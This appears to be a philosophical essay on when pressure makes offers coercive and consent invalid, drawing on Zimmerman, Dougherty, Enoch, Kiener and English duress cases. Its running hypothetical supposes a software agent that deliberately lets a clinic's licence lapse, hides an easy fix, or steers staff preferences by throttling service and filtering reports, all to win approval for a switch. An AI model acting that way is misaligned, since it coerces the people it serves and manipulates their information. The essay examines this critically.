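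The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy would place any coercion in the act that created the need, and suggests that the dispute over coercive offers is largely verbal. Goff (2013), in the philosophy blog *Featured Philosop-her*, gives a reason to consider creating the need and making the offer together. Goff divides a coercive act into being responsible for harming someone and then making them an unfavourable offer. A mugger puts his victim at risk by being there, and then offers to leave her alone if she hands over her money. On this analysis, ordinary robbery has the same structure as the island case, except that the mugger takes both steps at once. Whether the same party took both steps then seems more important than which step is the coercive one.

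### Whether prevention can do without rights

An editor of the journal that published Zimmerman's paper suggested two cases that severely test the paper's view. In one, a man who needs a car to earn his living saves and borrows to buy one. After he has used it for years, someone steals it and offers to return it if he does a moderately disagreeable task. In the other, the man got his car by stealing it from someone who owns many. Years later the owner finds it, takes it back, and makes the same offer.

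In both cases the proposer takes away a car that the man had and needed. The thief's offer is plainly coercive. Zimmerman says he is "just not sure" about the owner's offer, and that even if it doesn't seem coercive, we may have to abandon a few intuitions to keep a good theory. That is a large concession, since the only salient difference he can find between the cases is that the owner was within his rights.

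We can change the clinic case in the same way. Suppose the company running the agent had been lending its own licence to the clinic for free, and then stopped. The clinic would still be left with 50 if it refused to switch, but it would have less to complain about, because people may generally set terms for the use of what belongs to them.

Alexander, in *Zimmerman on Coercive Wage Offers* (1983), argues that without an appeal to rights, Zimmerman's prevention condition makes every offer coercive. An employer who offers a teacher $10,000 a week also stops the teacher from writing cheques on the employer's bank account, which the teacher would strongly prefer to working. Zimmerman therefore needs a way to distinguish preventing a better situation from merely not producing it. Alexander doubts that the difference between acts and omissions will help, because island owner B acts when he stops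 the worker from emptying his safe. Appealing to B's right to the safe would work, but it would make the account moralized.

The remaining test is subtraction, by which X prevents Y from having something if Y would have had it in a world without X. Alexander thinks this gives strange results for land and other natural resources. If two people share an island equally, each might have had all of it if the other did not exist. By this test, each prevents the other from having the whole island, and any job either offers the other could count as coercive.

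In *More on Coercive Wage Offers*, his reply of the same year, Zimmerman accepts something close to the subtraction test but narrows what counts as prevention. The proposer must stop the approver from making or obtaining the better situation independently, alone or with other people's help. Keeping something for himself, or stopping the approver from taking it, is not enough. Suppose B's worker turns down the job and starts building a boat from unclaimed material on the beach, and B's men smash it. B did not bring the worker to the island, but he is now keeping the worker there, so his offer has become coercive. The same is true if B foresees this and quickly acquires all the boat-building material first.

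The boat case seems right, but only if the material is unclaimed. If it belonged to B, stopping the worker from using it would be no different from guarding the safe. Zimmerman could say that holding something means having physical control of it, which involves no rights. But then the two car cases look alike again, since each man had physical control of his car until the proposer took it.

Subtraction doesn't settle the car cases either, because the result depends on what we remove. If we remove only the repossession, the man still has the car, so the owner has prevented him from keeping it. But if we remove the owner altogether, there may have been no car for him to steal. The clinic's case is ambiguous in the same way. The licence would still be in force if the agent hadn't decided to turn off the renewal, but if there had been no agent, that would depend on whether the clinic's staff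 would have remembered to renew it.

Zimmerman's extension of the condition adds to the difficulty. A man plans to sell a factory he built, then refuses when he learns that the buyers are workers who want to run it as a cooperative, because he wants to stop workers from finding a way out of wage labour. Without him there would be no factory, so by the subtraction test he prevents nothing. Zimmerman calls it prevention anyway, because the man would have sold in the normal course of events, and compares it to killing an infant by not feeding it. This may be the right verdict, but it brings back a baseline that proposers can change. If an owner had always refused to sell to cooperatives, another refusal would be part of the normal course of events and would not count as prevention.

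Zimmerman (1981) mentions a real case that is harder still. Workers and local supporters in Youngstown, Ohio, tried to buy a steel plant that its owner was closing. A study found the business essentially viable, but the group could not raise the capital. Zimmerman leaves open whether those who controlled the money prevented an alternative or merely failed to help it. If they merely failed to help, he says, capitalist wage offers are at most exploitive.

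The wider literature on doing and allowing harm suggests that ownership is difficult to leave out. In *If This Is My Body*, Woollard argues that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. She reasons that something truly belongs to a person only if he has special authority over it, and that this authority requires protecting what is his from intrusion by other people's actions and needs. If she is right, we might be able to identify prevention without mentioning rights, but we would need rights to explain why prevention is worse than not helping.

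A review of Fiona Woollard's book *Doing and Allowing Harm* mentions the awkward case of removing a safety net from under someone who is falling. It seems to matter whose net it is. If the clinic had paid for automatic renewal, the agent that switched it off removed a protection that belonged to the clinic. If the agent had instead been renewing the licence each year as an unrequested favour, it might only have stopped providing its own help.

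### Tying the offer to a weaker right

If prevention does need rights, those rights may not have to be decisive. A proposal in bioethics, made in a debate about paying research subjects, uses pro tanto rights, which have weight but can be overridden by stronger considerations. On this view, an offer is coercive when it involves breaching such a right and the person consenting has no other reasonable choice.

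The proposal's main example is a psychiatric patient whom a clinician is holding against his will because he may harm himself. He is becoming agitated, though not enough to justify medicating him by force. The clinician knows that the colleague taking over soon will inject him with more sedative than he needs. She offers him a choice between a suitable dose by mouth now and the risk of an injection later, and he accepts the dose. The offer seems coercive, but she appears to act permissibly and his consent appears valid. The right at stake is his right to run his own life, and the danger to him overrides it.

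This gives plausible answers in the car cases. The man who bought his car had a right to keep it, while the man who stole his car didn't have even the weaker kind of right. It also covers a clinic whose agent had a good reason to end the licence, such as a security flaw in the old software. The agent may have been justified overall and still have overridden the clinic's claim to decide for itself.

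But if the patient's consent is valid, we can no longer tell whether accepting an offer gives permission just from knowing that the offer is coercive. We know only that there is something to justify. The proposal must also specify which rights count. If people have a right not to be exploited, for instance, every exploitive offer violates it, and the proposal no longer distinguishes between the two island owners.

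### What the proposer intended

Zimmerman supports an intention condition by comparing two prosecutors. Prosecutor A believes he has a strong case and charges a man with trafficking heroin. It then occurs to him that the man has useful information, so he offers to let him plead guilty to possession if he testifies against his accomplices. Prosecutor B believes his case is weak on both charges, but knows the defendant doesn't realise how weak. He brings the trafficking charge to scare the defendant into pleading guilty to possession. Zimmerman's intuition is that only B's offer is coercive, and he says intention seems to be the only salient difference.

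The two prosecutors also differ in that B takes advantage of the defendant's ignorance and has little evidence for his charge. A cleaner test would give both prosecutors equally strong evidence and have B bring the charge only to get the plea. The contrast would then be much less striking, because the defendant would face a well-founded charge either way. Zimmerman notes that A would have brought the charge anyway and B would not, but he argues that we can identify what each would have done only by referring to their intentions.

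Other philosophers disagree about whether intention matters at all. Zimmerman reports that Nozick requires it and Frankfurt holds it is always irrelevant. Garnett discusses an awkward case that Nozick himself devised. In it, researchers studying how people react to robbery say "your money or your life" to a stranger and mean it, but they don't care which he chooses. He hands over his money in terror. He has surely been coerced, though nobody was trying to get him to pay. Garnett answers that the researchers do intend to confine him to two options, and they coerce him by closing off all the others.

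As Garnett defines it, a person suffers the harm of being subject to someone else's will only if the proposer has acted in order to get them to do something, normally by helping to leave them with no acceptable alternative. If I warn you that a bridge is unsafe and you take another road, I have not subjected you to my will, unless I sabotaged the bridge to make you take that road. The warning might be identical in both cases, so we could not tell them apart by examining only what I said.

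Garnett holds that an offer can itself leave someone with no acceptable alternative. This is how he explains the case of a buyer who gets a destitute man to sell a kidney without having made him poor. Both island owners could therefore subject the worker to their wills, although only A arranged his need. Garnett's account supports looking at whether the proposer created the need, but it does not require that the proposer did so.

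Garnett also allows for subjection without intention. A husband may be so self-absorbed that he never notices how his violent rages force his wife to do as he wishes. She is subject to his will, although he isn't subjecting her to it. Garnett reserves the word "coercion" for the intentional form but regards the unintentional form as a serious loss of freedom too. The distinction is useful for software agents, whose intentions are hard to establish, because a person can have a complaint about an agent's effect on them before anyone has decided whether the agent intended it.

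### Looking at the coercer's power

In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, Anderson argues that most theorists since Nozick have concentrated on the person coerced. They compare her situation before and after the proposal and treat the coercer rather like a natural disaster, which sets the terms of her choice but is not itself examined. Anderson thinks a theory should begin with the coercer's actions, intentions and power.

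Anderson supports this with a puzzle about threats. Once the victim has refused, carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off. A rational victim should therefore expect him not to bother, and should refuse. Anderson argues that threats work anyway because the parties are usually unequal. When one person can do another great harm with little loss to himself, the victim would be unwise to test whether he means it.

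A proposer who changes the circumstances first avoids this puzzle, because there is no threat left to carry out. The clinic might not have believed an agent's threat to cancel its licence, but it knows that the licence has already lapsed. Changing the circumstances first may therefore work for proposers who are too weak, or too closely watched, to make a credible threat.

Anderson also points out that coercers usually have to work to gain their power. A robber has to get and carry a weapon, let people know he has it and be ready for resistance. On this approach, the analysis should start before he speaks, because the preparation is part of what makes him able to coerce. It should also continue after the victim gives in, since yielding can leave the coercer stronger for next time. After the switch, the clinic's agent would still control its renewals, which a comparison of 80 with 50 or 90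 leaves out.

The account is only a sketch, and its central cases involve force and violence. Anderson expects it to extend to economic power and social status but does not work out how. The clinic's agent has no power except the access the clinic gave it. Because the clinic agreed to that access, knowing what the agent could do with it still leaves open which uses were improper.

### Three kinds of preparation

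Suppose the clinic could come to face the choice between 80 and 50 in three ways. In the *hostile* case, the agent lets the licence lapse to win approval for the switch. In the *negligent* case, the licence lapses because of careless programming, and the agent asks about switching a week later. In the *honest* case, the clinic has told the agent to reorganise its records. The new layout happens to suit the new system, and converting the records back for the old one would cost 40.

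If a loss of 40 is enough for a strong preference, the accounts give these verdicts.

| | Hostile | Negligent | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention alone | coercive | coercive | coercive |
| Prevention with intention | coercive | not coercive | not coercive |
| Breach of a defeasible right | coercive | coercive | not coercive |

The accounts agree about the hostile case, but Zimmerman's reply to Alexander complicates even that case by requiring the approver to strongly prefer the lost situation to the proposal as well as to the actual starting point. For the clinic, the lost situation is rated 90 and the proposal 80, a difference of only 10. Zimmerman says that the less exploitive an offer is, the less coercive it is, so a kidnapper who offers a job almost as good as those on the mainland might hardly coerce at all. This is a reasonable measure of how badly the worker does out of the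 deal, but a less convincing test of permission, because he never agreed to leave the mainland. The 1981 version, which compares 90 with 50, fits the question of consent better.

Adding the intention condition has an unattractive result in the negligent case, since a careless company would benefit from its own mistake. Zimmerman's later cases suggest a way to avoid this. He distinguishes putting someone in a bad position from blocking the way out of it, and counts both as prevention. Suppose the agent discovers that its own error caused the lapse and could restore the licence, but asks for approval to switch instead. The agent normally renews licences, so withholding this renewal resembles the factory owner's refusal to sell. Although the lapse was an accident, the agent is now deliberately leaving the clinic without its old system while asking for approval.

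The honest case shows that prevention alone is too broad a test. Most long projects become harder to abandon as they proceed, and a builder halfway through a renovation does not coerce the owner by asking which tiles she wants. The rights-based version handles this better because the clinic asked for the work. Its verdict would change if the agent had foreseen that the new layout would tie the clinic to the new system and said nothing. The clinic would then have agreed to the reorganisation without knowing an important consequence, and the agent would probably have breached a duty to disclose that consequence.

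An agent may also have mixed motives, reorganising the records partly because the clinic asked and partly because it wants the switch to go through. The difference Zimmerman noticed between his prosecutors helps here. If the agent would have chosen the same layout even if no switch were planned, its extra motive did not affect the clinic's options. But if it passed over an equally good layout that worked with both systems, the case is much closer to the hostile one.

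## Arguments about when pressure makes consent invalid

A coerced person can still give genuine consent, as the psychiatric patient who chose to take the sedative by mouth seems to have done. Consent can also be invalid even when the person who sought it was fully justified in pressuring the other to give it.

In *The Normative Functions of Coercion Claims*, Berman (2002) distinguishes whether a proposal is coercive from whether the person who gives in to it acts under coercion. He argues that moral facts help to settle both questions, because people make claims about coercion to meet a moral need. Someone deciding whether to blame a robber has a different need from someone deciding whether to enforce a contract, so the conditions for coercion may differ between the two cases.

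Garnett identifies three conclusions that such claims can support and gives a separate test for each. The proposer acts wrongly only if he proposes to violate someone's rights. Pressure reduces the other person's blame only if it makes what she did less wrong, as when a cashier hands over her employer's money at gunpoint. An agreement normally fails to bind only if the proposer secured it by threatening to violate someone's rights. Garnett notes that, for Berman, whether someone is bound is ultimately a question about responsibility.

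*Why does duress undermine consent?* (Dougherty, 2019) describes a case in which a justified threat still undermines consent. A mafioso will kill a man unless the man sincerely threatens to smash a club's windows if the owner keeps him out of the VIP area. The man is justified in making the threat because his life depends on it. But the owner still has a complaint about the threat to the windows, so letting the man in does not give him genuine permission.

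Pressure may also invalidate consent even when it is too weak to excuse wrongdoing. Dougherty thinks pressure excuses wrongdoing only if the person could not reasonably have withstood it, but he sees no need for such a threshold with consent. If you let a bully pinch you to save your glasses, he has no permission to pinch you, though the same threat might not excuse you for pinching someone else. Kiener, however, allows in his entry on coercion that a threat to break someone's windows may be too mild to invalidate consent. If Dougherty is right, we need only decide whether the pressure changed the clinic's answer, not whether the 30 points between its options are enough pressure.

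Garnett also describes a harm that doesn't affect whether consent is valid. A man tells his partner, who is deeply in love with him, that he will end the relationship unless she leaves her religious community. He is free to end it, so he threatens none of her rights, but if she complies she lives according to his will. Garnett thinks this harm comes from giving in. Someone who tells a gunman to go ahead and shoot has lost the same options as someone who hands over the money, but has not submitted to him.

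### A complaint about the price of refusal

Dougherty asks why pressure invalidates consent at all, and begins with two ways a customer could get into a club's VIP area. In one, he says that unless he is let in, he will stop coming to the club, which will cost it $1,000 in profit. In the other, he says he will spread false rumours that will cost it the same amount. The club is short of money, and the owner lets him in both times. The owner acts equally voluntarily in each case, but only the consent given to avoid the rumours is invalid, so a lack of voluntariness cannot explain why it is invalid.

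The proposer's intentions don't explain why pressure makes consent invalid. Suppose someone knows he will lose control and smash your glasses unless you let him pinch you, and he warns you out of concern for you. Your consent would still be invalid. The threatened act also doesn't have to violate the approver's own rights. If a terrorist will bomb a distant city unless a farmer lets him pinch her, the explosion would not violate her rights, but she can object to his making it depend on her answer.

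Dougherty's Complaint Principle covers all these cases. On the final version, an approver's consent is invalid, other things being equal, if:

- she consents only because someone is imposing a penalty on her refusal;
- she has a legitimate complaint against someone's making that penalty conditional on her refusal; and
- her complaint concerns the way the penalty changes her incentives for refusing.

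The last condition excludes unrelated grievances. Suppose the customer who threatens to stay away had promised never to make even legitimate threats. He wrongs the owner by breaking the promise, but the owner's consent is still valid because the owner's complaint is about the broken promise, not the consequences of refusing.

Dougherty explains the principle through an exchange of complaints. If the bully pinches you, you can complain, and he can reply that you agreed. You can then answer that he got your agreement by wronging you, so he cannot rely on it. This isn't circular, because we can explain why it is wrong to control people with such threats without first deciding whether their consent is valid.

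### A cost imposed before anyone asks

Read strictly, the Complaint Principle does not cover the clinic case, because it requires a penalty for refusing, and there was no request to refuse when the agent turned off the renewal. Dougherty sets aside offers that people accept because they are victims of wrongdoing, and suggests only that we start by asking whether these people have a complaint against receiving the offer.

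The lapse nevertheless works much like a conditional penalty. It reduces the value of refusing from 90 to 50 and leaves the value of accepting at 80. If the agent had said in advance that it would cancel the licence unless the clinic agreed to switch, the clinic would have faced the same choice between 80 and 50. By contrast, an agent that wasted 40 of the clinic's money would reduce both values, leaving refusing worth 50 and accepting worth 40, so the clinic would still refuse.

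Nobody has to state the condition, either. Dougherty considers someone who lets a man pinch them because they have heard, correctly, that he smashes the glasses of people who refuse. The consent is invalid even though the man has said nothing and may not intend to influence anyone. But he would impose the penalty after a refusal, whereas the clinic's loss has already happened. To apply the principle to the lapse, we have to count a burden that falls only on people who refuse as a penalty for refusing, no matter when someone imposed it.

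We can avoid stretching the word "penalty" by looking at what the proposer owes when it asks. If the company running the agent wrongly caused the lapse, it presumably owes the clinic the 40 needed to restore the licence. If the company will not pay, refusing costs the clinic 40 it should not have to bear, and the clinic can object to that now. If the company promised to restore the licence after a refusal, the clinic would no longer have that complaint. An unrelated overcharge would make no difference, because the company would owe that money whatever the clinic answered.

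Applied this way, the principle covers a lapse caused by a bug as well as a deliberate one, and it gives the company a way to make later consent genuine. It works less well when nobody can restore what the approver lost.

An earlier lapse can also make the approver fear another. Dougherty (2020), in *Coerced Consent with an Unknown Future*, argues that consent is invalid if the approver gives it because she believes, or thinks it possible, that refusing would bring an illegitimate penalty. The penalty need not be real, so if the clinic agrees to switch because it fears losing its other licences too, its consent is invalid even if the agent would have left them alone. But the feared penalty must be one that would wrong the approver, so a sports player who takes a steroid test to avoid being dropped from the team consents validly.

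Dougherty admits that this principle is hard on people who receive consent in good faith without knowing about the fear. It seems hardest when the fear is unreasonable, and the 2019 paper was more cautious about that case. A company whose agent has already let a licence lapse has less reason to complain, because it can easily tell the clinic that refusing will not affect anything else.

### Consenting to this rather than that

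The clinic agreed to switch rather than pay 40 to get its licence back, but it never agreed to switch rather than keep a licence that was still in force. Enoch (2024), in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, argues that we always consent to one thing rather than another, though the alternative often goes unsaid.

Someone who pays a thug to avoid a beating consents to paying rather than being beaten, and may even be proud of choosing correctly. But he does not consent to paying rather than keeping his money and staying unharmed. Enoch holds that the relevant contrast depends on which options the person consenting is entitled to, and against whom. The victim is entitled, against the thug, to keep his money without being beaten, so the thug has no valid consent to take it.

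In one of Enoch's examples, a drug company sells you medicine that you need to stay alive, and your agreement to pay seems valid. In another version, someone first steals the medicine from you, then offers to return it for a payment. Accepting would leave you better off than you were after the theft, but you were already entitled to the medicine, so the relevant comparison is with having it without paying him.

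For the clinic, this means that if the agent owed it the renewal, the clinic's consent has to be measured against the 90 it would have had. This holds even if the agent made no threat and intended nothing. But the clinic has no claim against the agent over the supplier's price rise, so it can't insist on a comparison with the original 100. In this case, the clinic is entitled to what it would have had if the agent had done nothing, which is the inaction baseline.

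Suppose the price rise had reduced the old system's value to 70 instead of 90. After the lapse, refusing would be worth only 30, but the clinic would have switched even without the lapse. On Dougherty's principle, its consent is valid because the lapse did not cause it. Enoch could presumably agree, since he does not require approvers to have the contrast explicitly in mind. An agent could check this by asking the clinic whether it would still want the switch if the licence were in force.

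Enoch also raises a problem about consent given in stages. Suppose someone consents to B rather than C, and later to A rather than B. Enoch suspects that they have not thereby consented to A rather than C, though they would be under rational pressure to do so. If Enoch is right, an agent that gets approval for each small change does not necessarily have approval for the whole change. A stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each request only with the world just before it, would miss this difference.

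Like Wertheimer's theory, this view depends on knowing what people are entitled to, so it is open to the same disputes about rights. Enoch acknowledges that the emphasis on entitlements is not new, but he adds an explanation of how the same consent can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. This matters most when one person causes the predicament and another asks for consent.

### When a third party applies the pressure

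A man under threat of a beating hires a bodyguard. He agrees to pay only because of the threat, but the bodyguard is still entitled to the fee. Enoch explains that the man's right not to be threatened by the thug is a right against the thug, not against the bodyguard. When the man deals with the bodyguard, the threat is part of the background, much like a natural disaster. If injustice by anyone were enough to invalidate consent, very few real-world agreements would be valid.

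According to Dougherty, a threat gives reason to doubt that consent is valid, but the person consenting can sometimes remove that doubt. In one example, a bully will smash a woman's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot, so she asks the bystander to smash the teapot. Her consent is valid because she sincerely authorises the bystander to act for her in circumstances beyond his control. But if the bully demands only that she ask a stranger to pinch her, her request does not give permission, because she doesn't want the stranger to do it.

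Dougherty adds that "beyond his control" refers to what the recipient of consent can control at any time. An agent therefore can't make an irreversible change and then treat the result as beyond its control. It may be unable to restore the licence when it asks for consent, but it could have left the renewal on.

Kiener (2022), in *Consenting Under Third-Party Coercion*, focuses on the conduct of the person who receives consent. In a case he takes from Joseph Millum, someone threatens to beat a woman unless she gets a tattoo. She explains this to a tattooist, who can't stop the threat in any other way, and asks him for the tattoo. Kiener argues that the tattooist does not wrong her, since she cannot reasonably resent him or demand an apology. The tattooist did not use coercion to obtain her consent, even though it was motivated by the threat.

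On Kiener's account, a recipient obtains consent by coercion if he does any of the following:

- applies the coercion himself, or collaborates with the person who does;
- exploits it to get something that even the coercer had not demanded;
- helps it succeed by denying the victim another way out that would impose no unreasonable cost on anyone.

If the tattooist charges five times his usual price, the woman's consent to the tattoo is still valid but her consent to the price is not. Benefiting from the work is not exploitation in itself. But if he could end the threat with a phone call and refuses, her consent to the tattoo is invalid too. Kiener extends this to culpable ignorance. A kidney donor's consent is invalid if the surgeon should have noticed that an uncle was coercing her and could easily have declared her an unsuitable match.

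In *Consenting Under Coercion*, Bajaj and Tomlin (2023) agree that a recipient may sometimes act on coerced consent, but deny that such consent is fully valid. They compare two cases in which someone threatens to kill a woman. In the first, she can survive only by having sex with another man. In the second, she only has to say that she consents. She agrees in both cases, and the man knows about the threat. Bajaj and Tomlin think he may act on her agreement only in the first case, where the sex is necessary to save her life.

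Bajaj and Tomlin consider two cases in which a woman agrees to sex to save her life. In one, she must actually have sex to be saved, while in the other, saying yes is enough. They conclude that her consent is defective in both cases, because what an act will achieve does not normally determine whether consent to it is valid. They argue that her defective consent weakens the man's duty not to have sex with her but doesn't remove it. If the sex is needed to save her life, saving her outweighs the weakened duty, though it would not outweigh the full duty if she refused. If saying yes is enough, he has no comparable reason to have sex with her. They add that he wrongs her even when he acts permissibly, and that calling the sex fully consensual would be insulting.

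Kiener can reach the same verdicts without degrees of validity. When the woman only has to say yes, the man can avoid harming her by not having sex with her, so if he goes ahead, he denies her an easy way out. Kiener applies the same reasoning to someone who receives bank login details in an envelope, with a video of the owner writing them down at gunpoint. The owner has already escaped, so the recipient can protect her by not logging in.

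The two accounts still disagree about whether a recipient who acts permissibly has wronged the victim. Kiener seems right about the tattooist, who has done everything he could for the woman. Bajaj and Tomlin describe the sexual case better, since it would be strange to say that the man got ordinary consent. One drawback of their view is that a victim cannot choose to keep the recipient's act from wronging her. They reply that she can permit the act while holding that it wrongs her, which the usual view does not allow.

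On their view, partly valid consent is never enough by itself. If the teapot's owner tells the bystander she doesn't care and he can smash it if he likes, they think he should leave it alone. If she had sincerely asked him to smash it, he would have had the further reason he needs.

### Profiting from another agent's damage

Suppose one company's agent wrongly lets the clinic's licence lapse, and a second company's agent then offers to sell the clinic the new system. The second agent played no part in the lapse, like the factory owner in Zimmerman's island case who finds a worker already stranded. Accepting is still worth 80 to the clinic and refusing 50. Kiener discusses threats, as do Bajaj and Tomlin, so we have to extend their accounts to damage that nobody has tied to a demand.

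If the second agent charges its usual price and can't restore the licence, the clinic's consent is valid by Kiener's test, even though the agent's company profits. If the agent multiplies the price because the clinic is desperate, the clinic's consent to the switch may be valid while its consent to the price is not. If the agent could reactivate the licence at almost no cost but conceals this, it has denied the clinic a way out, and the clinic's consent to the switch is invalid as well.

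If the lapse counts as severe coercion, Bajaj and Tomlin would call the consent at most partly valid, even at the usual price. The second agent would then need a compelling reason to proceed. An urgent need for working patient records might be enough, but a company's wish for a sale would not. If the clinic could manage safely for a week while the first company restored the licence, the second agent should probably wait.

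Enoch also considers what the recipient knows. If a thug orders someone to give money to a bystander who knows about the threat, the bystander should take the money only for safekeeping and then return it. A bodyguard who knows his client is under threat has no such duty to return his fee, because nobody is entitled to his services for free. The second agent resembles the bodyguard if it charges for real work. But if it can easily offer a temporary arrangement until the clinic recovers its licence, the clinic may be entitled to that offer.

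Enoch thinks consent is invalid if the recipient is working with the person who makes the threat, and he allows for intermediate cases, such as a bodyguard who does little to stop threats because they are good for business. Two agents could be connected in this way without exchanging messages, for instance if one company runs both and profits when one repairs damage done by the other. The clinic's claim would then be against that company, which could not avoid it by giving the two tasks to separate programs.

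### Changing what the approver wants

A proposer can also leave the options alone and change how the approver values them. Suppose the licence never lapses, but after months of influence from the agent, the clinic values the new system at 95 instead of 80, and still values the old one at 90. It agrees to switch and gains 5 by its present preferences. It would have refused before the agent influenced it.

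The Complaint Principle does not cover this case, because refusing carries no penalty. Contrasting the new system with a working old one doesn't help either, because the clinic now prefers the new system. Enoch treats the origin of preferences as a separate question about validity. A thug's threat makes it relevant that his victim would rather pay than be beaten, but the threat does not create that preference. Garnett likewise distinguishes subjecting someone to your will by arranging their preferences from doing so by arranging their options.

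In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew considers a case in which you offer a visitor an ornament because you always want others to have what they want. You sincerely hold this preference and endorse it on reflection, but you acquired it because your family punished you whenever you sought something for yourself. Pettigrew thinks the visitor would still do wrong by taking the ornament, though less wrong than if you had not offered it.

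In another case, you consent to a risky operation because your society has taught you that only productive lives have value. Pettigrew argues that whether such a preference can support effective consent depends on how unjust pressure produced it. There is nothing wrong with valuing productivity in your own life or with being generous, and outside influence alone can't be the problem, since it shapes nearly everyone's preferences.

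He contrasts these cases with Holt, who never wanted children but has one to escape social penalties and pressure from a partner. Raising the child changes how Holt sees parenthood, and play that once looked dull comes to seem like part of forming a bond. If Holt later agrees to have a second child, that consent is fully effective, even though injustice led to the experience that shaped it. Holt formed the new preference by attending closely to parenthood. Punishing someone for having the wrong preferences leaves them much less room to decide what they want, and controlling their information deprives them of other ways of thinking.

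The same reasoning applies to how an agent might change the clinic's valuation. If the agent gives slower service to staff who defend the old system, they may come to like the new one to avoid trouble. If it shows them only reports that favour the new system, they lack the information to judge it. A month's trial that lets staff discover the system's merits and faults for themselves is much closer to Holt's case, even if the agent should have asked first.

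Pettigrew's distinction is harder to apply when the proposer controls what people attend to. An agent could run the trial only in quiet weeks, or assign the difficult records to the old system. Staff would still attend to the new system itself, but the agent would have chosen what they could learn from it. Pettigrew is writing about unjust social pressure, so his account also leaves open how much a salesman may do to make people like a product. But his emphasis on freedom to make up one's own mind is a reason to examine how the agent ran the trial as well as what staff said afterwards, at least when the agent manages the clinic's information.

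### Verdicts on four versions of the clinic case

In each version below, refusing is worth 50 to the clinic and accepting is worth 80. The clinic understands its options, and no one has manipulated its preferences. The proposer charges an ordinary price. When someone else caused the predicament, the proposer was not involved and had no easy way to fix it. In the version with a natural cause, a flood destroys the equipment that runs the old system.

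In the version with permitted means, the proposer has been lending the clinic a licence for free and exercises its right to stop. The case is harder if the proposer offers to continue the loan in return for an unrelated favour. Dougherty gives the example of someone who is entitled to publish a politician's racist email but demands to see the politician naked to keep it private. The politician has no complaint against publication itself, but does have one against making it depend on that demand, though Dougherty admits to being unable to explain fully why. A test that only compared the result of refusing with what the politician is entitled to would miss this problem.

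The table extends the accounts to damage done without a threat, and marks where a verdict depends on that extension.

| Who caused the predicament | Dougherty | Enoch | Kiener | Bajaj and Tomlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proposer, by breaching a duty | invalid, if the earlier cost counts as a penalty on refusal | invalid | invalid, if the lapse counts as coercion or the proposer could easily reverse it | invalid, if the lapse counts as coercion |
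| A third party, wrongfully | valid, if the clinic sincerely asks for the switch | valid | valid | partly valid, if the lapse counts as severe coercion; the proposer needs a further reason to act |
| Nature | valid | valid | valid | valid |
| The proposer, by permitted means | valid, unless the clinic can object to a condition attached to the loan | valid | valid | valid |

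## Court decisions on agreements made after one side weakened the other

Judges have decided real disputes much like the clinic's. In English law, a party that signs a contract under duress, or illegitimate pressure from the other side, can later withdraw from it. The pressure is usually a threat to do something unlawful, such as break an existing contract. But a party that has already weakened the other may only need to threaten something lawful, such as withholding its help. The doctrine of lawful-act duress covers these threats. English judges seldom find it, and in the two best-known commercial examples, one side had weakened the other before making its demand.

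In the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021), all five judges accepted that a party claiming economic duress must prove three things:

- the other side used illegitimate pressure;
- the pressure caused the party to agree; and
- the party had no reasonable alternative to giving in.

The clinic could easily show that the lapsed licence led it to approve the switch. If it could have recovered the cost of restoring the licence, it might struggle to show that it had no reasonable alternative. But courts have had the most difficulty deciding what makes pressure illegitimate.

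### Forgery before a settlement

Borrelli v Ting was a final appeal from Bermuda, and the facts here come from the Privy Council's 2010 judgment, *Cosimo Borelli and others v James Henry Ting and others*. James Ting had run Akai Holdings, an electronics group that reported assets of more than $2 billion in January 1999. It collapsed later that year, owing an estimated $1 billion more than it had. Liquidators took over to recover what they could for its creditors.

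Before the agreement, Ting obstructed the liquidators for about two years. He had a legal duty to help them, but he missed meetings, ignored their questions and never explained why the company's books for the three years before the collapse were missing. The liquidators were short of money, so they arranged a deal that would raise about HK$46.6 million from the company's stock exchange listing. It needed approval from three quarters of the shares voted. Two companies that Ting controlled held 5.2% of all the shares, which was enough to defeat the deal at the meeting on 25 November 2002. When the chairman refused their votes because of faulty paperwork, Ting had someone type up new documents and forge his signature. He later got a messenger to swear that the signature was genuine.

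The liquidators asked a court in Bermuda to disallow the votes. They needed a ruling by 31 December, after which the buyer could withdraw. One judge stepped down after Ting's side objected to him, the next broke her arm, and a third stepped down after more objections.

At the end of December, Ting demanded that the liquidators stop investigating possible claims against him and promise never to sue. In return, he would drop his opposition. They signed the settlement on 30 December and received the money the next day. In 2006 they sued him, alleging that he had taken HK$407.8 million from the company, and he replied that the settlement protected him.

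The Privy Council held that the liquidators could withdraw from the settlement because Ting had them "over a barrel". They already believed, correctly, that he had used forgery, so the settlement didn't fail because he had deceived them about it. The deadline pressure was partly bad luck, but that didn't help Ting, because the hearing the judge missed was needed only because of his opposition. By dropping that opposition, he only did what he should have done from the start.

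Ting's lawyers also argued that the settlement could not be undone, because the parties could not return to their position just before signing. The court answered that Ting had created that position by illegitimate means, and that withdrawing from the settlement put the parties where they would have been without those means. Comparing the settlement only with the liquidators' predicament on 30 December, as a stepwise inaction baseline does, would have made it look like a favour. The court's comparison is closer to the inaction baseline, but it removes only Ting's illegitimate acts, not his running of the company altogether.

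### A breach, a promise and a deadline

The owners of the ship Cenk Kaptanoglu had agreed to provide it to carry scrap metal from the Mississippi to China. According to Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *Progress Bulk Carriers Ltd v Tube City IMS LLC (The “Cenk Kaptanoglu”)*, the contract gave them no right to substitute another ship. The charterers, who were hiring the ship, had promised their own buyers that the scrap would leave by 30 April 2009. Mondaq's *Progress Bulk Carriers Limited v. Tube City IMS LLC (Cenk K)* gives most of the dates.

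| April 2009 | Event | Part it played |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The owners agree to provide the ship | contract |
| 7 | They hire it out to someone else without telling the charterers | preparation: breach |
| 16 | The charterers find out | |
| 18 | The owners promise to find another ship and pay full compensation | preparation: assurance |
| 18–27 | The charterers rely on the promise; their buyers agree to wait, but only for a lower price | time runs out |
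| 27 | The owners offer $1–2 off per tonne, far less than the charterers' loss | |
| 28 | The owners offer the other ship at $2 off, on condition that the charterers give up their claims for the delay | demand |

The charterers accepted under protest. Arbitrators later found that the charterers could withdraw from the waiver, and Mr Justice Cooke upheld that decision in the High Court in 2012.

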